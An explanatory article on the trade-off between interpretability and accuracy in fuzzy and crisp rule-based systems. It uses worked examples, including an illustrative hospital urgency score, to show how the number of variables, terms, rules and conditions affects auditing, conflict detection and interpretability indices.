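# Interpretability and accuracy in rule-based systems: why fewer linguistic variables and shorter rules are easier to audit, and what they cost

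## What are linguistic variables, terms and rules, and what does auditing them involve?

A rule-based system is a computer program that works out its answers from if-then rules, such as "if the temperature is high, then open the valve". Engineers use such programs to control machines, and hospitals and banks use them to sort cases. They are appealing largely because a person can read the rules and check them. Most people can get through four short rules in a minute, but four hundred long ones may be too many even for the person who wrote them. However, a smaller system may also give more wrong answers, and researchers have argued for decades about how much accuracy one has to give up for rules that people can follow.

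Many of these systems are fuzzy, meaning that their rules use words like "low" and "high" that a measurement can partly fit. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists trains, lifts, cement kilns and nuclear reactors among the things engineers had applied fuzzy control to.

### Variables, terms and rules

The basic vocabulary goes back to Lotfi Zadeh, whose *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973) defined a linguistic variable as a variable whose values are words or phrases instead of numbers. For example, height is a linguistic variable when its values are "tall", "not tall", "very tall" and so on, rather than measurements in centimetres. Each of these values is a linguistic term, or label.

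A program can't calculate with a word like "young" until the word has a numerical meaning. A membership function gives it one, as a curve that assigns to each number a degree, from 0 to 1, to which the term applies. Zadeh's curve for "young" stays at 1 up to the age of 25 and then falls according to the formula 1 / (1 + ((age − 25)/5)²). A person of 30 is young to degree 0.5, and a person of 40 to degree 0.1. These degrees measure how well the word fits a known age, so they are not probabilities.

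Zadeh also wanted to build new terms from existing ones. "Very", for instance, squares the degree, so a man who is old to degree 0.8 is very old to degree 0.64. With "very", "not", "and" and "or", two or three basic words can produce endlessly many terms. Lee's formal definition keeps this approach and has five parts: the variable's name, its set of terms, the range of numbers the terms describe, a procedure for forming the names of terms, and a procedure for giving each term its meaning. Builders often skip the name-forming procedure and use a short fixed list. Lee's example for speed has three terms: "slow" for anything below about 40 miles per hour, "medium" for speeds close to 55, and "fast" for anything above about 70.

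The set of terms that divides one variable's range is a partition, and the number of terms in it is the granularity. The curves normally overlap, often so that the degrees at any point add up to one. TU Delft's course text *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* advises keeping the number of terms small, "say nine at most", so that each one still means something. It also points out that a coarse term hides differences between values. If "low" has a flat top from 0 to 5 degrees, every temperature in that interval is fully "low" and the rules treat them all the same.

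The if-part of a rule uses terms in one or more conditions, each a single test such as "temperature is high", and the then-part gives the result. A rule's length is its number of conditions, so variables that the rule leaves out don't count towards it. All the rules together form the rule base.

Reducing the number of variables is different from reducing the number of terms, though people often confuse the two. *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*, by Casillas, Cordón and colleagues, lists the number of input variables and the number of linguistic terms as separate influences on how understandable a fuzzy system is, along with the number of rules, the shape of the curves and the type of model. For example, a system might score how urgently a patient needs attention from temperature and heart rate, with three terms for each and one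 rule for every combination of terms, which makes nine rules. Removing heart rate leaves three rules, and patients with pulses of 60 and 120 then get the same score whenever their temperatures match. Cutting the terms for heart rate from three to two leaves six rules, and the score still depends on the pulse, but more crudely. Shortening a single rule is different again, because "if temperature is high, then urgency is 80" ignores the pulse while other rules still use it.

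### One inference by hand

The same two-variable system is small enough to work through on paper. The numbers are illustrative and have no medical standing. The temperature terms are "normal", "raised" and "high", with triangular curves that peak at 36, 38 and 40 °C. The heart-rate terms are "slow", "medium" and "fast", with peaks at 60, 90 and 120 beats per minute. Each triangle falls to zero where its neighbour peaks.

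A patient has a temperature of 38.5 °C and a pulse of 100. The temperature lies a quarter of the way from the peak of "raised" to the peak of "high", so it is raised to degree 0.75, high to degree 0.25 and normal to degree 0. The pulse lies a third of the way from 90 to 120, so it is medium to degree 0.67 and fast to degree 0.33.

The next step is to find the strength of each rule. With two conditions joined by "and", one common method multiplies the two degrees. Four of the nine rules come out above zero, or "fire":

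| If temperature is | and heart rate is | Strength | Urgency in the then-part | Strength × urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raised | medium | 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 | 40 | 20.0 |
| raised | fast | 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.25 | 60 | 15.0 |
| high | medium | 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.17 | 70 | 11.7 |
| high | fast | 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.08 | 90 | 7.5 |

The other five rules contain "normal" or "slow" and have strength zero. The final urgency score is the average of the four outputs, weighted by strength. The products in the last column add up to about 54 and the strengths add up to 1, so the score is about 54.

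To reproduce the score, somebody needs the curves, the rule weights and the meaning of "and" as well as the list of rules in words. Zadeh's version of "and" takes the smaller of the two degrees instead of multiplying them. The four strengths then become 0.67, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.25, and the same patient's score rises from 54 to about 58. Builders sometimes attach a rule weight, a number that increases or reduces one rule's influence on the result. A weight of 0.5 on the first rule would halve its strength and raise the original score to 59.

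### Word outputs, numeric outputs and crisp rules

The rules in the example end in numbers, but in a Mamdani rule the then-part is a word too, as in "then urgency is moderate". The name comes from an early experiment in which Mamdani and Assilian converted a human operator's stated rules of thumb into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1999), a reprint of their paper from the 1970s, reports that the controller worked far better than they had expected.

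Because each output is now a curve, a Mamdani system needs an extra step. TU Delft's example is a gas burner with three rules: low oxygen flow gives low heating power, an OK flow gives high power, and a high flow gives low power. The program cuts off each rule's output curve at that rule's strength, then keeps the highest value at each point across the cut curves. It then takes the centre of gravity of the resulting shape. For an oxygen flow that is roughly OK, the shape has heights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1 at power levels of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the centre of gravity is at about 72.

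Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, instead put a linear formula of the inputs in the then-part. They applied the method to a water-cleaning process and a steel converter. In the hospital example, such a rule might be "if temperature is high and heart rate is fast, then urgency = 10 × temperature + 0.5 × heart rate − 370". According to IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model*, an online reference entry, such models keep the interpretability of fuzzy rules. Casillas and colleagues disagree because they think the formula obscures what a rule recommends, though it allows a much closer fit. For a person who has to check the rules, Casillas and colleagues seem to be right. The if-part is as readable as before, but hardly anyone can tell whether the 10 or the 370 is right without first working out some scores. They find a plain number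 easier to read than a formula but harder than a word, because every rule can have its own number, which leaves the rules without a common vocabulary for their outputs.

A condition in a crisp rule, such as "temperature above 38", is either true or false, so 37.9 and 38.1 can lead to quite different answers, whereas a fuzzy system would move gradually from one to the other. Crisp rules are mainly arranged as lists or sets. In a rule list, the program checks the rules in order and uses the first one whose conditions all hold. The seventh rule therefore has a hidden extra condition, that none of the first six applied. A rule set has no order, so a reader can take each rule by itself, but several rules may apply to the same case and give different answers. The builder then has to add a way to resolve conflicts, such as a vote. The classic expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that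 held specialists' knowledge as rules, also mostly had crisp conditions, sometimes with a number for how certain each conclusion was.

### What an auditor does

An audit is a check, by someone other than the builder, of what a system does, why it does it, and whether its rules are complete, consistent and acceptable. In practice this comes down to five rather different jobs:

- tracing one decision back to the rules behind it
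- reading the whole rule base
- looking for gaps and contradictions
- judging each rule against knowledge of the field
- predicting what a change would do

Tracing usually starts with a complaint, such as when a patient has waited too long and a relative asks why the score was only 54. The auditor repeats the calculation and finds that the rule for a raised temperature and a medium pulse, which has an output of 40, accounted for half the total strength. In *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar regard this ability to explain an inference as the most important reason to prefer interpretable fuzzy models, because it convinces users that the model is reliable. They are thinking particularly of medicine, where a human expert is responsible for the decision. An auditor should want more than a convincing explanation, since a clear explanation can persuade people to accept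 a bad rule as easily as a good one.

Tracing one case also leaves most of the system unexamined. The patient above activated four of the nine rules, so a mistake in the other five could go unnoticed until another patient activated the faulty rule. Auditors therefore read the whole rule base, which is the part of the audit that grows most obviously with the system's size.

Gaps can be hard to see from the words alone. The nine rules cover every combination of terms, but they still miss a temperature of 42 °C if the triangle for "high" peaks at 40 °C and falls evenly on both sides, reaching zero at 42 °C. That temperature then belongs to no term, so no rule fires and the weighted average becomes zero divided by zero. TU Delft's coverage condition prevents this by requiring every value in the range to belong to at least one term to a degree above zero. The usual repair is to keep the last curve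 at 1 for everything beyond its peak.

Contradictions are just as easy to miss. Suppose two rules both applied to a high temperature and a fast pulse, but one gave an urgency of 90 and the other 10. A patient at exactly 40 °C and 120 beats would score 50, with no sign of the conflict. Even a duplicate rule changes the result, because the weighted average counts it twice. A second copy of the first rule in the table would lower the patient's score from 54 to 49. In a crisp rule list, the second copy would never be used.

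A rule base can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the world. "If temperature is normal and heart rate is fast, then urgency is 10" contradicts nothing else in the system, but a nurse would object at once, because a racing pulse without fever can be a sign of bleeding. Alonso and colleagues expect comparing rules with common sense and expert knowledge to expose those that a program has learned from misleading data, or by fitting the data too closely. This comparison only works if the nurse uses the words as the program's curves define them. A nurse who calls 38.5 °C "high" when the program does not will be approving a different rule from the one in the program.

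The effects of some changes are easy to predict. If the builder raises the first rule's output from 40 to 50, the patient's score rises by half that amount, to 59, and patients for whom the rule does not fire are unaffected. Changing what a word means has wider effects, since a new peak for "raised" alters all three rules that contain it.

### Accuracy and error

Casillas and colleagues define accuracy as how closely a model's responses match those of the real system. When the answers are categories, such as "admit" or "send home", researchers usually measure accuracy as the share of cases the model gets right and error as the share it gets wrong. When the answers are numbers, they typically average the squared difference between the model's number and the true one.

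Measured accuracy depends heavily on which cases are counted. Training error is the error on the data used to build the model, and test error is the error on data the builder set aside. In an invented example, a large rule base gets 3% of its training cases and 8% of its test cases wrong, while a small one gets 6% and 7% wrong. The large one makes half as many errors on the training data but slightly more on the test data, because some of its rules fit chance patterns in the training data. Casillas and colleagues accept that removing redundant and inconsistent rules can improve accuracy on new cases.

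In general, though, they treat interpretability and accuracy as contradictory aims, so improving one usually worsens the other. On this view, removing each variable, term or condition makes the rules easier to read and the answers somewhat less accurate.

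## Why is a rule base with fewer variables, terms and conditions easier to check?

Much of the case for small rule bases comes from counting the items an auditor has to check, regardless of how people read. The number of variables, terms and conditions determines how many items there are to go through when reading every rule, tracing a decision or looking for gaps. However, reducing each of the three helps with a different part of the audit, and short rules also create a problem of their own.

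### The size of the table

A complete table has one rule for every combination of terms, so n variables with k terms each need k^n rules. For example, *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms* describes a combat decision-support system with four inputs: fuel, weapons, time to intercept and danger. Each has three terms, such as "full", "half" and "low" for fuel, so the table needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. It would need 625 rules with five terms each, and 2,401 with seven.

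| Variables | 3 terms each | 5 terms each | 7 terms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| 3 | 27 | 125 | 343 |
| 4 | 81 | 625 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 243 | 3,125 | 16,807 |

Suppose a builder wants to shrink the table of 625 rules, which has four variables with five terms each. Dropping one variable leaves 125 rules, while cutting every variable to three terms leaves 81. If the table had only three variables, the same changes would leave 25 and 27 rules, so dropping a variable would be slightly better. Dropping a five-term variable always divides the number of rules by five, whereas going from five terms to three divides it by 5/3 once for every variable, so a coarser partition removes more rules when there are more variables.

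*Recommendations on Designing Practical Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Systems* (2019) makes the same calculation for two inputs: going from three terms to nine raises the number of rules from 9 to 81. It recommends at most seven terms per input, to save computing time and because working memory is limited. Builders with many variables often have to use far fewer. Riid and Preden point out in *Interpretability improvement of fuzzy rule-based classifiers via rule compression* that the growth of the table often forces builders to use coarse partitions, which give only a limited understanding of the system being modeled.

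The formula applies only to complete tables, though. If a program instead places a few rules where the data lie, the number of rules no longer depends on the number of variables. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) reports that 81 inputs caused no interpretability problem on a superconductor dataset, but that large numbers of rules did. With 50 rules, the program could not keep all the curves distinct within a limited range without leaving gaps or making the terms less meaningful. This is a fair objection to counting variables alone, but if each rule tests all 81 inputs, even five rules give a reader 405 conditions to check. Riid and Preden add that rules placed in this way lose their common vocabulary, because "high" no longer has one meaning across the rule base.

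### Tracing one decision

An auditor tracing a single decision only needs to check the rules that fired. In the hospital example, four of the nine rules fired because the patient's temperature and pulse each belonged to two terms. *Automatic Temperature Setpoint Tuning of a Thermoforming Machine* (2017) explains that with overlapping triangles of this kind, at most two terms per input can have degrees above zero at once. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) gives the same limit for other single-humped curves, as long as each curve reaches 1 somewhere and the degrees always add up to 1.

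When two terms are active for each of n variables, up to 2^n rules fire: four for two variables, eight for three and sixteen for four. This number doesn't depend on k, the number of terms per variable. With four variables, using three terms instead of five cuts the table from 625 rules to 81, but an auditor still has to work through up to sixteen rules and multiply four degrees for each. Removing one variable and keeping five terms leaves a larger table of 125 rules, but at most eight fire, and each needs only three degrees. An auditor who answers complaints one at a time therefore gains little from coarser terms, but removing a variable halves the number of rules to check.

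Removing conditions can shorten the trace too. A rule that tests only two of the four variables can replace up to four of the sixteen rules that fired, and calculating its strength takes one multiplication instead of three.

Using fewer terms per variable reduces the number of test cases. Suppose the auditor wants every rule to fire at least once. One test value can activate two neighbouring terms, so a variable with five terms needs three values and a variable with three terms needs two. With four variables, the auditor needs 3^4 = 81 test cases if each variable has five terms, and 2^4 = 16 if each has three. Dropping one variable and keeping five terms for the others would take 3^3 = 27.

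### Short rules and how they clash

A rule with L conditions covers k^(n − L) cells of the table, because every variable it leaves out can take any of its k terms. In the table of 625 cells, a rule with four conditions covers 1 cell, a rule with three covers 5, a rule with two covers 25, and a rule with one covers 125. Five one-condition rules, one for each temperature term, would therefore cover the whole table, but the system would use only temperature.

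Programs that learn fuzzy rules often leave out a variable by giving it a special term, "don't care", whose degree is always 1. *A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses this device to limit each rule to two conditions. The number of possible rules is then

k² × n(n − 1)/2 + k × n + 1,

where the three parts count the rules with two conditions, one condition and none. For ten variables with three terms each, this gives 436 rules instead of 59,049.

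Limiting rules to two conditions reduces their number much less in small systems, and can even increase it. Four variables with five terms each give 171 rules with at most two conditions, compared with 625 in the full table, but three variables with three terms each give 37, compared with 27. The trace can also get longer. If a system with four variables kept every possible short rule, up to 33 of them would fire for one case (24 with two conditions, 8 with one and 1 with none), compared with up to 16 in the full table. Short rules therefore make tracing easier only if the builder keeps a small selection of them. *KANFIS* (2026), a learning method, aims for two or three conditions per rule and penalises rules that fire on the same cases.

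Short rules often overlap, because two rules exclude each other only if they test the same variable for different terms. Two complete rules from different cells always differ in this way. "Temperature is high" and "heart rate is slow" test different variables, so some patients will meet both conditions. In the table of 625 cells, two such rules share 25.

This does no harm if both rules give the same answer. But suppose the hospital's rules include "if temperature is high, then admit" and "if heart rate is slow, then send home", and a patient arrives with a temperature of 39.5 °C and a pulse of 66. On the curves used earlier, the temperature is high to degree 0.75 and the pulse is slow to degree 0.80. The answer depends on how the program settles the clash:

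| Method | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp list, temperature rule first | The first rule that applies decides | Admit |
| Crisp list, pulse rule first | The first rule that applies decides | Send home |
| Strongest rule wins | 0.75 against 0.80 | Send home |
| Strongest rule wins, pulse rule has weight 0.5 | 0.75 against 0.40 | Admit |

The wording of the two rules doesn't change from row to row. Riid and Preden say the most common way to classify cases with fuzzy rules is to let the strongest rule win. Ishibuchi, Yamamoto and Nakashima, in *Hybridization of fuzzy GBML approaches for pattern classification*, also use rule weights, so someone who reads only the wording can't tell which rule will win.

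A nurse might suggest fixing this with an exception, "if temperature is high and heart rate is slow, then admit", because a high fever with a slow pulse can be a sign of typhoid. This works in a rule list if the exception comes before the other two rules. It doesn't work if the system applies the strongest rule, because the exception's strength is only 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, while the pulse rule's is 0.80. The product of two degrees can't be greater than either of them, so the longer rule can't be stronger than both shorter ones without extra weight. Here it would need a weight above 1.33.

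The number of possible clashes rises very quickly as rules are added. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) divides the range of possible inputs into regions according to which rules fire together. Within each region, any of the rules that fire might win. If each possible winner in each region counts as a separate crisp rule, N fuzzy rules can amount to as many as N × 2^(N − 1) crisp ones, which is 4 for two fuzzy rules, 32 for four and 5,120 for ten. A system reaches this limit only if every combination of its rules can fire together.

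Clashes are also common in practice. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) examined crisp rule sets that two widely used programs, Orange and Boomer, had learned from data. In Orange's sets, which had at most about three conditions per rule, roughly half of the pairs of rules with different answers could apply to the same case. In Boomer's, 99% could. Boomer deliberately adds up the votes of many overlapping rules to get accurate answers, which makes the high figure less surprising but also means that hardly any of its rules can be read alone.

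A builder can forbid overlap, which usually takes more rules. Riid and Preden built fuzzy classifiers for four standard sets of data, with and without such a ban, and then removed every condition they could without causing an error:

| Data | Overlap allowed | No overlap between rules with different answers | No overlap at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 7 rules, 14 conditions | 7 rules, 11 conditions | 7 rules, 12 conditions |
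| Wines | 4 rules, 16 conditions | 10 rules, 16 conditions | 10 rules, 20 conditions |
| Breast cancer (30 measurements) | 9 rules, 93 conditions | 19 rules, 41 conditions | 22 rules, 52 conditions |
| Breast cancer (9 measurements) | 13 rules, 56 conditions | 20 rules, 44 conditions | 22 rules, 55 conditions |

In the larger breast cancer problem, the ban on clashes raised the number of rules from nine to 19 but cut the average rule from about ten conditions to about two. The larger set is probably still easier to audit, because its rules are short and can't contradict each other. However, Riid and Preden required every classifier to fit all the data without error and kept no cases aside for testing. In the version with no overlap at all, ten of the 22 rules cover a single patient each and may well reflect measurement errors. Riid and Preden also concede that classifiers without overlap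 are essentially no longer fuzzy.

### Finding gaps and contradictions by machine

A program can search for gaps and clashes more reliably than a person. An early example comes from ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a chapter of a 1984 book about the medical expert system MYCIN, describe a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules for four kinds of fault:

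- conflict, when two rules apply to the same case and give different answers
- redundancy, when two rules apply to the same case and give the same answer
- subsumption, when two rules give the same answer but one has extra conditions, so that the other already covers all its cases
- a missing rule, when a case needs an answer and no rule gives one

The checker first grouped the rules by the quantity they set and the context in which they set it, such as the dose of a particular drug within a particular combination of drugs. For each group, it collected everything the conditions tested, listed every combination of values, and worked out which rules applied to each one. It then showed the builder a table of the results with the suspected faults marked.

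Suwa and colleagues first published the method in 1982, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, with an example about the dose of the drug cytoxan. A builder had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had caused any errors. The group had seven rules, which tested three things with two values each, so there were eight combinations:

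| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First treatment cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80, and 76 as default | – |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67 | Redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | 76 as default | – |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82, and 76 as default | – |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600 and 69 | Conflict |
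| No | No | No | 76 as default | – |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rules 80 and 76 gave different doses for the same patient, but the checker did not report a conflict because ONCOCIN used rule 76 only when all the ordinary rules had failed. Rules 600 and 69 were both ordinary rules, but only rule 69 reduced the dose to allow for the patient's blood counts. All four faults concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose, and a wrong dose would probably be most dangerous for these patients.

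Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while they were building ONCOCIN. It suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked and found conflicts and redundancies, mostly caused by rules that had been given the wrong context. It once proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and in discussing why, the team realised that several yes-or-no variables would work better as values of a single variable. Such a change also makes the table smaller. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, for example, but if only four can occur, one variable with four values is enough. Both the programmers and the cancer specialists found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues do not count the errors they found, though, so it is hard to tell how much the checker improved the system.

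The checker could not determine by itself whether something was a mistake. A table of all combinations will include impossible cases, such as pregnant men, that need no rule. Of the four faults, Suwa and colleagues consider only conflict to be always an error. A builder may create subsumption deliberately, by putting a specific rule first and a general one after it as a default. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, argue that a checker should report such pairs anyway, because the rules might later run on a program that tries them in a different order.

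Preece and colleagues also worked out how the checking effort grows with the size of the rule base. To find conflicts and redundancies among r rules, the checker must compare r(r − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3,240 pairs for 81 rules, 7,750 for 125 and 195,000 for 625. The search for missing rules must cover all m^p combinations of values for p variables with m values each. (Preece and colleagues print this as p^m, but the cytoxan table has 2^3 = 8 rows, not 3^2 = 9.) With ten variables, going from two values to three raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to 59,049, and a fourth value raises it to more than a million.

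According to Preece and colleagues, the method was feasible for ONCOCIN only because the contexts divided its rules into small groups. In two of their own rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, over 90% of the rules set the same quantity, so sorting by quantity would hardly have reduced the work. The checker also compared rules only in pairs, so if A leads to B and B leads to C, it would miss that a rule from A to C is redundant. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program from Lockheed that added checks for circular chains of rules and for conditions that nothing can satisfy.

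A checker of this kind can list the combinations of terms in a fuzzy system, but it has to treat conflicts differently. ONCOCIN's values were mutually exclusive, whereas in a fuzzy system a temperature of 38.5 °C is both "raised" and "high". Rules for neighbouring combinations are therefore supposed to fire together and give different answers. Only rules that give different answers for the same combination are suspicious.

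Siala and colleagues avoid listing all the combinations by using a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions together. They compare two rules by using it to look for a case that satisfies the conditions of both, and they find gaps by looking for a case that satisfies no rule. They can also include background facts. For example, given that only people aged 18 or over have a salary, the solver finds that "age above 10" adds nothing to a rule that already requires a salary. Finding all the clashes in the Orange rule sets, which averaged 175 rules, took 76 seconds on average, but 12 of the 127 sets exceeded the one-hour limit.

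### How hard is it to explain a decision?

A relative of the patient who was sent home might ask which facts were enough to settle the decision, or what would have had to be different for the hospital to admit the patient. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues studied how much computation it takes to answer such questions for crisp rule lists and rule sets with true-or-false features (*Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, 2025). They proved that having few rules helps with both questions. For any fixed number of rules, the time to find the shortest explanation grows only as a fixed power of the size of the system, even with long rules and many features. This guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest, because the time can still increase enormously with each added rule.

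Short rules alone do not make a rule base easy to check. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that finding a set of facts sufficient to settle the decision remains hard even when no rule has more than three conditions. "Hard" here means that no method can do this for every rule set in time bounded by a fixed power of the system's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof is closely related to the search for missing rules. Suppose every rule in a rule set leads to "admit" and patients whom no rule covers go home. If the rules together cover every possible patient, the system admits everybody, so explaining why a particular patient was admitted requires no facts about that patient. Finding out whether the rules cover everyone means checking them for gaps, which is already a hard problem with three conditions per rule. The difficulty lies in how hundreds of rules fit together,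 even if each one is easy to read.

Short rules make it faster to find which facts would have to change for the system to give a different answer. Ordyniak and colleagues' method picks a rule with a different answer and changes the facts needed for that rule to apply. If an earlier rule in the list still applies, the method tries to make one of that rule's conditions false, and repeats this until the chosen rule decides the case. With at most *a* conditions per rule and at most *c* changed facts, the running time grows in proportion to *a*^*c* times the square of the system's size. For five changes, *a*^*c* is 243 with three conditions per rule and 100,000 with ten.

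Splitting a large system into many tiny ones does not solve the problem. Ordyniak and colleagues also studied systems that take a majority vote among several rule sets, and found that explanations remain hard to find even if each set contains only a default answer and one rule with two conditions. An auditor could easily understand each rule set and still be unable to explain the vote.

If a rule set has no clashes, a sufficient explanation is easy to find. Siala and colleagues proved that when a rule applies to a case and no rule with a different answer can apply at the same time, the facts that the rule tests are enough to settle the decision. In the hospital example, "the temperature is high" does not fully explain an admission, because a slow pulse might have sent the same patient home. If neither the pulse rule nor any other rule could contradict the temperature rule, the high temperature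 would be a complete explanation. If the rule set also has no redundant conditions, every fact in the rule is needed, and the auditor can copy the shortest version of that explanation straight from the rule.

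## Can a small rule base still be hard to understand?

Keeping the number of rules and conditions low only helps if the words in them mean what a reader expects. If a programmer swapped the curves for "low" and "high", the rule base would have as many rules, terms and conditions as before, but everyone who read it would misunderstand it. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, therefore separate size from meaning in their review of how researchers measure interpretability. They also separate the rules from the partitions, which gives four groups of measures:

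| | Rules | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of terms, number of variables |
| Meaning | No contradictions, few rules firing at once, a transparent rule structure, a close match between the model and what it describes | Terms that cover the range, differ clearly, each fit some value fully, and have degrees that add up to about one |

Most research uses measures of size, and Gacto and colleagues found no widely accepted measure of meaning. The number of rules is one of the most common measures, but they consider the total number of conditions more complete because it reflects both how many rules there are and how long they are. The two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. In Riid and Preden's larger breast cancer problem, for example, the classifier with 19 rules had fewer than half as many conditions as the one with nine. For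 partitions, most researchers just limit the number of terms, although Gacto and colleagues think that when there are many variables, removing some should often come first.

Researchers agree more on what the terms should be like. Alonso and colleagues want neighbouring terms to be easy to tell apart, but also want every value in the range to fit at least one term reasonably well. These demands conflict because moving two terms' curves apart eventually leaves a gap between them. The usual compromise is to let neighbouring curves cross at a membership degree of 0.5. Alonso and colleagues also want some terms to peak at values that already mean something to people, such as the freezing point of water or normal body temperature.

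Terms should also keep their order. In *Partially Supervised Learning of Fuzzy Classification Rules*, Klose (2004) gives a test for triangular curves. "High" lies above "raised" only if its left foot, peak and right foot are each further right than those of "raised". Suppose "raised" runs from 35 to 43 °C with a peak at 38, and "high" runs from 38 to 40 °C with a peak at 39. The peaks are in the right order but the right feet are not, so 41 °C counts as "raised" to degree 0.4 but not as "high" at all. A word should also have the same curve in every rule that uses it.

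### Scoring two rule bases with Nauck's index

Several researchers have tried to reduce interpretability to one number. Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, tested an index designed for fuzzy classifiers that also works for other rule-based systems that divide their variables into sets. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, give the formula as

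index = comp × cov × part,

where

- comp is the number of output terms divided by the total number of conditions in all the rules
- cov is the average coverage of the input variables, which is 1 if the degrees add up to one everywhere and lower if they add up to more or less
- part is 1/(k − 1) for a variable with k terms, averaged over the input variables

Their first example has three rules for tipping a waiter: poor service gets a cheap tip, good service an average one and excellent service a generous one. With three output terms and three conditions, comp is 1. The curves cover the range properly, so cov is 1. With three terms, part is 1/2, so the index is 0.5.

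The hospital's nine rules have 18 conditions in total. If their outputs were three words instead of numbers, comp would be 3/18, or 0.167, and the index would be 0.167 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.083. A table of 81 rules for balancing a seesaw scores only 0.011 on the same index.

This ranking is sensible, but the index can also rise when a reader has more words to learn. If the nine hospital rules used seven words for urgency instead of three, comp would rise to 7/18 and the index to 0.194. This is less of a problem in classification, where the task determines the number of classes.

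The index also changes little when a system has certain serious faults. For example, a system might use only temperature, with three rules and a triangle for "high" that falls to zero at 42 °C. Its average coverage between 36 and 42 °C is 5/6, so the index drops from 0.50 to 0.42. That drop is small, given that the system can't produce any score for a patient at 42 °C. Swapping the curves for "normal" and "high" wouldn't change the index at all.

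Razak and colleagues scored the interpretability of hierarchical systems, in which the output of one small rule base is an input to the next. Splitting the seesaw table into three tables of nine rules raised its score from 0.011 to between 0.10 and 0.12, depending on the arrangement. However, the tables pass on intermediate quantities known only as y1 and y2, and nobody can compare a rule about y1 with experience. Razak and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether many layers are easier to interpret than many rules, and want to check the index with real users. For *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009), Alonso, Magdalena and González Rodríguez ran a web poll on the most used indexes. They doubted that any index was widely accepted, since understanding depends so much on a person's background.

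### Private terms, drifting terms and rule weights

A small rule base can still mislead a reader if the same word means different things in different rules. Suppose a hospital has just two rules: "if temperature is high, then admit" and "if temperature is high and heart rate is fast, then call a doctor". A reader would conclude that the hospital admits everyone for whom it calls a doctor. But if "high" starts at 39 °C in the first rule and peaks at 38.5 °C in the second, the hospital will call a doctor for a patient at 38.5 °C with a fast heart rate but won't admit them.

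Rule bases in which each rule has its own curves are common. In *FRULER*, Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín (2015) call them approximative and say that they are usually more accurate but can be hard to understand. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* aims to improve a learning method whose original version is an extreme case. That version creates a separate curve for every distinct value in the data, and many of these curves are too similar for each to have a meaningful name.

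Builders have a good reason to use private terms, which can follow a slanting border between classes more closely. Klose proved that the borders always run parallel to the axes, whatever shape the curves have, if all rules share their terms, every combination of terms has a rule, and the strongest rule decides. Such a classifier can only approximate a slanting border in steps. A border slants, for example, when a doctor starts to worry at a lower pulse the higher the fever is. Klose thinks that a few private terms can still get understandable names if they keep their order.

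Shared terms can also become misleading when a program tunes them to fit data. Take the rule "if temperature is raised, then urgency is moderate", where "raised" originally peaks at 38 °C. If tuning moves the peak to 37 °C, a healthy person's temperature now counts as raised to degree 1. The wording of the rule doesn't change, and neither does Nauck's index, as long as the neighbouring curves also move so that the degrees still add up to one.

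Rule weights can reverse the decision a reader would expect from the wording of the rules. In the earlier clash between "if temperature is high, then admit" and "if heart rate is slow, then send home", suppose the weights are 0.46 and 0.68. A patient with a temperature of 39.2 °C and a pulse of 75 matches the first rule to degree 0.60 and the second to degree 0.50, so without weights the patient would be admitted. But the weighted strengths are 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.28 and 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34, so the patient goes home. With these weights, everyone with a pulse of 69 or less goes home, however high the fever, because the first rule's weighted strength can never exceed 0.46.

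Researchers disagree about whether to allow weights. In *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Nauck (2000) recommends adjusting the curves instead. According to Klose, Nauck's main argument is that a weight is usually equivalent to a changed curve. Giving the admission rule a weight of 0.46 is the same as giving that rule its own version of "high" that never rises above 0.46, so no temperature counts as fully high. Ishibuchi and Nakashima used the same equivalence to argue that the builder should tune the weights and leave the meanings of the words unchanged.

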